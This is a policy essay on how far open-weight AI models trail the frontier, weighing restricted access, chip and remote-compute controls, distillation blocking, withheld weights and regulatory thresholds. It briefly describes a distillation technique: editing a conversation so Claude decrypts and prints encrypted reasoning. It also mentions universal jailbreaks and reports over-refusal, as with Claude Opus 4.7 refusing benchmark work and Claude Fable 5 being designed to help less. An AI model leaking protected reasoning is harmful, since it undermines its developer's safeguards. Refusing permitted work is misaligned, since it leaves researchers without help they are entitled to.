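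A smaller drawback of secrecy is that it lets rumours spread. In November, rumours of a broken internet circulated for days before Anthropic released a separate set of theoretical papers on the 30th. In *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, Knodel (2026) complains of breathless commentary and says that people paid little attention to cryptographers' existing preparations for broken algorithms. Outside experts who reviewed the papers found no practical threat to the standards in use.

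### What restriction costs

#### Small defenders

The launch partners were mostly very large organisations. A town's water company or a small software firm had no access, although criminals attack them too. Such organisations benefit when Microsoft or the Linux Foundation repairs software they use, but those repairs don't fix programs they wrote themselves or a badly configured network. They would need the model for those problems.

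Open-weight models can help small defenders. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* points out that a defender can run one on code and logs that must stay on site. Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity. Even Fasano and colleagues, who criticise the release of GLM-5.3, acknowledge that it can help people secure their systems. Restricting access therefore harms small defenders, and the harm grows the longer the restriction lasts. The developer can reduce it by admitting more of them, as Anthropic did in June when it invited about 150 more organisations to join.

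#### Power over who gets access

When Anthropic chooses the trusted users, a private company decides which bank gets the best security tool first. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the named launch partners. Leaving the choice to the government can make it political. An article in Lawfare warns that an arbitrary approval process, with unclear rules and contested legal authority, is unlikely to make anyone safer. Given the reported clashes between Anthropic and the US government, the article suggests that approval may depend as much on good relations as on safety.

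Toner proposes keeping restrictions narrow and temporary, which limits how much power anyone gains from them but does not settle who should decide on access. Published criteria and a fixed end date would help more, because an excluded company could see why it was left out and for how long. A restriction that the developer can renew indefinitely comes close to the permanent control that Toner opposes.

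#### A hidden frontier

If developers keep their best models to themselves, the public cannot tell how far AI has advanced. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased version of Claude had produced the new results in its theoretical papers. Five days later, in their joint statement, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that unreleased models had also found the weaknesses behind the NSA's warning (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). Both companies evidently had in-house models that could do things no released model had been publicly shown to do. Outsiders do not know how far ahead those models are. They also cannot work out how much of the preparation time has passed, because the companies are withholding the dates of discovery.

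A developer can restrict a model without hiding it from everyone. CAISI tested Mythos Preview when most people could not use it, and Anthropic and OpenAI promptly told the government about the cryptographic weaknesses. So officials can know about a capability when the public does not, but a hospital planning next year's security budget has to rely on what they say. According to Lawfare, rules about releasing models miss dangers that arise when companies use them internally. Restricting customers' access does not reduce those dangers and may increase them if developers come to rely on models that few outsiders have examined.

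#### Is restriction already pointless?

In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Tom Uren (2026), who writes a cybersecurity newsletter, agreed in June with the Five Eyes agencies that nobody could any longer keep powerful hacking tools from malicious users. He was right about where things were heading but about two months early. The best open-weight model at the time, GLM-5.2, was not yet as good at hacking as Mythos Preview. Until Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, the Glasswing partners could continue their repairs with a tool that attackers did not have. Since then, keeping Mythos Preview from the public has no longer denied attackers its exploit-building ability, although it may still deny them others.

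### The lag that matters to defenders

Defenders need to know the lag for the capability that threatens them, which can be much shorter than the overall lag. CAISI assessed that GLM-5.2 trailed the frontier by two months less in hacking than overall, so a defender who had planned around the overall lag would have been two months late.

The difference was larger for Mythos Preview. Chinese models would need 11 months to match its overall capability, according to scaling01's forecast, but GLM-5.3 matched its ability to build exploits in less than five. Developers can focus post-training on one skill, so open models can match a frontier model on that skill long before they match its other capabilities.

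The lag for a dangerous capability can also be longer than average, as Epoch AI's figures for hacking suggest. This is especially so if developers hold that capability back, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. But defenders have only until the first open-weight model reaches the capability to prepare, even if most others remain far behind. One company's caution therefore gives them no extra time if another company publishes such a model.

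Hacking abilities spread at different speeds. Open models caught up at finding flaws before they caught up at exploiting them, which helps defenders, who seldom need to exploit the flaws they find. Open models are still well behind on long attacks across a whole network, so a company worried mainly about those may have more time than GLM-5.3's exploits suggest. In biology the lag is much less certain. SaferAI estimates that it is only "a few months" for GLM-5.2, while some of the defences Toner suggests, such as a universal flu vaccine and the capacity to produce vaccines quickly, would take years to build.

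## Measures meant to lengthen the lag

If the lag gives defenders too little time, one answer is to lengthen it. The US government is trying to limit the chips that Chinese developers can use, and the leading AI companies are trying to stop rivals from training on their models' outputs. Some safety researchers also want developers to withhold the weights of dangerous models. These measures address different causes of catch-up.

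| Measure | What it removes | When new models would show the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Chip and remote-access controls | followers' computing power | after the next large training run |
| Blocking distillation | leading models' answers and reasoning | after the next round of post-training |
| Withholding weights | the public's ability to download a model | at once |

In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says he expects a block on distillation to hurt some Chinese companies first, because they use other models' outputs in post-training for interim releases. He expects limits on rented chips to hurt later, when the companies attempt the large pre-training runs that a new flagship needs.

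### Chips and rented computing power

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. After it stopped Chinese companies from ordering the chips through overseas affiliates in 2023, many rented time on chips in South-east Asian data centres instead, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. The US has also loosened its controls at times. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* ended the presumption that the US would refuse licences to export Nvidia's H200 to China, and introduced case-by-case review.

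A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence when a data centre outside the US rents more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* puts the limit at roughly 750 H100s. If each of those chips did 400 trillion useful operations a second, training a model like Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 on them would take more than seven months.

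WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the rule counts data centres that share work as one. A chip supplier must presume a violation if a data centre cannot or will not provide enough information to show that it complies. Some companies that already rent chips to Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission to continue. The rule separately requires licences for advanced chips shipped to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for buyers based in the US.

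#### How much time the rule could gain

ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips make up a fifth of China's AI compute, but a third of the compute it can use to train the most advanced models. It forecasts that every ten percentage points of rented compute the rule stops will delay China's frontier compute by slightly more than a month by the end of 2028. For a six-month delay, the rule would have to stop between 50% and 60% of rented compute.

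Losing six months of compute growth sets capability back by less than six months, because the compute needed for a given capability is also falling. Suppose Chinese developers lost all their rented chips, so that the compute gap grew 1.5-fold. If their compute otherwise grows 4.1-fold a year and the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the loss adds ln 1.5 / ln 12.3 years to the lag, or about two months. If the requirement falls 16-fold a year, the loss adds little more than one month.

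The effect on one company can be much larger, and the lag of open models depends on the company with the best one. At the end of 2026 that company is Moonshot, which rents its training compute and prefers overseas providers. A person with knowledge of its operations told Reuters that Moonshot expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas access. The person also said that Chinese data centres could not make up the shortfall. In that case, Kimi K4 might slip to around the middle of 2027. If Moonshot lost three-quarters of its compute, an illustrative figure, its lag would grow by four to seven months under the same formula.

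Releasing models less often lengthens the lag even if each new model comes out as close to the frontier as the last one did. The lag grows until a better open model appears, so on average it exceeds the release-day lag by half the interval between releases, which is three months for a six-month interval and six months for a yearly one. The actual increase would probably be smaller, because Moonshot also publishes updates between major releases and a competitor could publish a better model before Moonshot's next release.

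The chip rule could also delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5, a model with roughly three trillion weights, from its planned November release to the first quarter of 2027 or later. In the meantime, Z.ai has released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion weights. Z.ai says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three to four times that size, the kind of workaround that chip shortages encourage.

#### How the rule could fail

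ChinaTalk considers the rule's reach the largest unknown in its forecast. The rule exempts computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos for users. The company behind the two largest data centres in Johor, Malaysia's main hub for Chinese tenants, gets 69% of its revenue from a technology company with a leading short-video platform, probably ByteDance. If officials read the exemption broadly, much of that capacity could be exempt. The rule also leaves out data centres inside the US, although ChinaTalk expects the government to clarify this. Chinese companies may also continue to get chips through intermediaries. Moonshot is looking for computing power in Europe, where the rule also applies.

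The rule may also be open to challenge in court. WilmerHale points out that the Bureau of Industry and Security used to advise that its export rules did not cover selling computing power as a service. The bureau had backed a bill to give it authority over such sales, but Congress has not passed it. According to Sheppard's *BIS Buys A New Toaster* (2026), the bureau now holds that its 2023 rule already prohibited the rentals, which may surprise many companies that believed they were complying.

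#### Huawei's chips as a substitute

Chip controls could backfire by giving Chinese companies a reason to make domestic chips work. On 1 December DeepSeek published the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model for large numbers of users on Huawei's Ascend 950DT. Lianhe Zaobao's *DeepSeek公开华为晶片推理数据 国产算力商业化提速* reports that each Huawei chip earns about 118 yuan ($18) an hour at off-peak prices, 37% of what an unnamed competitor's chip earns. The Huawei system takes 277 milliseconds to start answering, compared with 205 for the competitor's.

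TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 950DT* identifies the competitor as Nvidia's Blackwell generation and explains why the Huawei chip performs as well as it does. Writing an answer depends mostly on how fast a chip reads its memory, and the Ascend 950DT has half the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's GB200. Reading a long prompt depends more on calculation speed. The Ascend's peak speed is only 17% of the GB200's, and it processes prompts at a third of the GB200's rate. Pre-training also depends mainly on calculation speed, so DeepSeek's results do not show that Huawei's chips can train a frontier model.

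Huawei's chips can still help with training indirectly. Every request that DeepSeek serves on a Huawei chip leaves an Nvidia chip free for other work, and running models takes about two-thirds of all AI compute worldwide. DeepSeek can divide its work this way because its published code supports both companies' chips, according to Global Times' *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*. How much work it can move to Huawei chips depends on how many Huawei can make.

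Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by VOA, calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs. Chan expects the performance gap to widen in the near term, but Chinese AI to become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time. Before the new rule, Anson Ho of Epoch AI thought the gap was unlikely to narrow much within two or three years but was much less sure about what would happen later. The controls therefore gain the most time now, and the US may have less leverage if it wants to impose similar ones in 2030.

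### Blocking distillation

Distillation undercuts the chip controls because one expensive query to an American model can give a follower what would otherwise take much more of its own compute. If the Institute for Progress is right that distillation has saved Chinese developers about 6.5 months, blocking it completely would add at most that much to the lag. The actual increase would be smaller, because followers can pay human experts or use other models instead.

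Banning accounts is the simplest defence but the easiest to evade, because resellers can open new ones. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* adds that the company caps the usage of persistent offenders and charges them for queries it blocks.

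Most of the technical effort goes into hiding the model's reasoning, but encrypting it was not enough. Anthropic explains that a user could edit the conversation before an encrypted block of reasoning and get Claude to decrypt and print the block, so the company changed its API to make this harder. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes operators who, from early July 2026, also extracted reasoning by manipulating their exchanges with the model, without breaking its encryption or getting into a database.

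In October Anthropic said that distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer tokens of reasoning than before, though it can count only the extraction it detects. What distillers still extract may also be useful. In September the company had linked nearly 200 million exchanges to suspected distillation. If exchanges fell in the same proportion as reasoning tokens, a comparable campaign would still yield 2 million to 20 million of them, more than the 800,000 or so examples DeepSeek used to distil R1 into smaller models.

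Some evidence suggests that the barriers have slowed followers. One person told Reuters that better safeguards had contributed to GLM-5.5's delay, and another said they had slowed Moonshot as well. But The Business Times reports that Moonshot has begun to distil models from Google and Meta instead. Barriers around two companies' models are much less effective when a third company sells access to a model good enough to distil, and nobody can put such barriers around an open-weight model.

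The defences also have drawbacks. Anthropic says it has turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic. It reports that its classifier, the program that looks for extraction attempts, wrongly flags fewer than one in 1,000 cases. If each case is a single request, that could still mean up to a million mistakes for every billion legitimate requests. Anthropic went further with Claude Fable 5. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) highlights a passage in the model's documentation saying it was designed to be less helpful with requests about building frontier models, such as designing pre-training pipelines. University researchers who study training methods can run into the same limits as competitors.

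#### The legal position

Distillation is not illegal in itself, according to a Reuters report in Khaleej Times. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict it, but those terms are hard to enforce against a foreign company that signed up under false names. In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US might impose sanctions or add companies to its Entity List, which restricts their access to American technology, if covert distillation amounted to intellectual property theft. Either measure would let the government act without suing anyone in China. Sanctions might also deter cloud companies elsewhere from dealing with the accused developers, but they would not remove models that people have already downloaded.

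### Withholding or delaying weights

Chip controls and distillation barriers do not affect a model that a developer has already trained and wants to give away. Limiting its release requires persuading or compelling the developer to hold something back.

Moonshot voluntarily removed cybersecurity data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which cut the odds of success on one hacking test by a little more than half. Removing the data is more durable than training a model to refuse, because people who download the model can switch off refusals but would have to supply the missing training themselves. Yet the public version scored 75% on ExploitBench in Moonshot's own tests, against 32% for K3 in government tests. The two results may not be strictly comparable, but the public probably got a model that is better at hacking than what it had before.

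Z.ai kept its data private and delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks while vetted partners tested the model. Such a delay costs the developer little, because it can sell access through its own service in the meantime. A government could turn the practice into a rule requiring developers to let an independent body test a model before they publish its weights, and to withhold the weights if the model exceeded a set level of dangerous ability. Henry Papadatos of the safety non-profit SaferAI expressed the position behind such a rule when he told The Next Web that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities".

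A national rule would bind only developers and hosts within the country's reach. The best open-weight developers are in China, where the government has backed open models. According to Graham Webster of Stanford, Chinese rules target political content and social stability more than catastrophic misuse in hacking or biology. But China might restrict its models for other reasons. In July its commerce ministry talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, according to a Reuters report relayed by China AI Dispatch's *The Silicon Curtain*. Such a policy could lengthen the lag of downloadable models more than anything Washington has tried, since the best American open-weight model was almost six months behind in December.

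#### The case for openness

Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that defenders need open models too. His company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach involving OpenAI, and he says that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos replies that attackers adapt faster, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week while a hospital needs longer.

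Each is right about a different kind of defender. Hugging Face has engineers who can set up a large model during an emergency, but hospitals usually lack such staff. An open model helps a hospital mainly when a security company builds a product around it, which takes time, whereas a criminal needs only one working attack. Delangue's argument is strongest for finding flaws, where open models have already caught up and defenders gain the most.

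Defenders of openness can also point out that closed models have weak safeguards too. The non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals on almost any subject, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But xAI and Google can repair those models for every user at once. Outside companies have tried to add similar protection to open models. Mistral has released Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that screens text and images against written rules. A company can use it to keep its own system within those rules, but it doesn't stop an attacker, who can run an open model without it.

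### Why compute and revenue thresholds miss followers

Legislators often want to regulate only the most powerful models, so they need a simple way to identify them. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and is therefore subject to extra duties, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The table compares Epoch AI's estimates of models' training compute with their scores on Epoch's capability index. The compute estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative.

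| Model | Released | Access | Training compute (FLOP) | Above the EU line | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | closed | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | yes | 126.0 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | closed | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | yes | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | closed | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | yes | 150.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | open-weight | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | no | 140.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | December 2025 | open-weight | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | no | 146.5 |
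| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | open-weight | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | no | 148.2 |

A fixed compute threshold covers the first model to reach a capability but misses many of the later ones. Followers train later, when better methods have lowered the compute needed for the same result, and distillation can lower it further. Kimi K2.5 scored within two points of GPT-5 with about an eleventh of the compute, and the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap heavily. Kimi K2.5 fell below the threshold, while GPT-4, which was nearly three years old and scored 22 points lower, was above it.

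The best open models will probably cross the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. If the compute of Moonshot's models rises 4.1-fold a year, a successor to K2.5 would pass the threshold in less than five months, so Kimi K3 may already be above it. Smaller models with the same abilities as K2.5 would still fall below it. Article 51 of the AI Act lets the European Commission designate such a model anyway if its capabilities are equivalent, but someone has to test it first, and by then people may have downloaded it.

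Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. If regulators keep a threshold fixed, they will have ever more models to supervise, but raising it to keep the number manageable will exempt more of the models that trail the frontier.

From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The revenue threshold spares small companies the cost of compliance, but revenue is an even poorer guide to danger than compute. Amazon exceeds the threshold whether or not anyone uses Ergo. A successful model can push a smaller company over it, but only after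 the weights are released. Moonshot's annualised revenue was below $500 million in June 2026, the month before it released Kimi K3, and more than twice that in August. Z.ai took in only about $140 million in the first half of the year, when it released GLM-5.2.

The White House's voluntary testing framework reviews certain closed frontier models for cyber risk but, as of August 2026, did not cover open-weight ones, according to The Next Web. CAISI does test leading open models, but the evaluations it has published came after release. By then they could warn defenders about a model but could not affect whether the public got it. Testing before release matters most for open-weight models, since a closed developer can correct a mistake later.

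A threshold based on what a model can do would avoid most of these problems. It would apply equally to a leader that spent a billion dollars and a follower that matched it cheaply. But it would be harder to administer, because testers would have to examine many models, and the results can depend on details such as how many tokens a model may use. Regulators could still use compute as a first filter for which models to test, as long as they do not treat a low figure as proof of safety.

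### Whether a longer lag is desirable

The case for lengthening the lag is that it gives people more time to prepare. A longer lag might also let a leading company spend longer testing a model without losing customers to a cheap open alternative, although another closed company could still take them.

A longer lag would cost buyers money. If, hypothetically, a developer earns an extra $600 million a month until an open model catches up, lengthening the lag from four months to eight would cost its customers another $2.4 billion. The money would go to a few companies, some of which also advise governments on chip controls and distillation. Their evidence may be sound, but they have a financial interest in how governments respond to it. American companies have also come to rely on the models that these measures would delay. The share of their OpenRouter tokens that went to Chinese models rose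 from 11.5% at the start of 2026 to 45% in early July, according to China AI Dispatch.

A longer lag would make open-weight models less useful to outside researchers, who can examine and retrain them in ways that no API allows, because the models would resemble the frontier less. Researchers cannot always test a closed model even when they have access to it. SaferAI could not finish a benchmark of Claude Opus 4.7's hacking ability because the model refused so often. GLM-5.2 refused nothing, which makes it more dangerous but also much easier for an independent group to assess.

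These drawbacks depend on how broad a measure is. Chip controls delay a few dangerous abilities by delaying everything a follower's model can do, including translation, medical research and helping users find flaws in their own software. Removing hacking data from one model, or holding back its weights for a few weeks of repairs, deprives the public of much less. The narrower measures are preferable where they work, but they need the cooperation of every developer close to building a model with the dangerous ability, whereas the US can impose chip controls without asking any of them.
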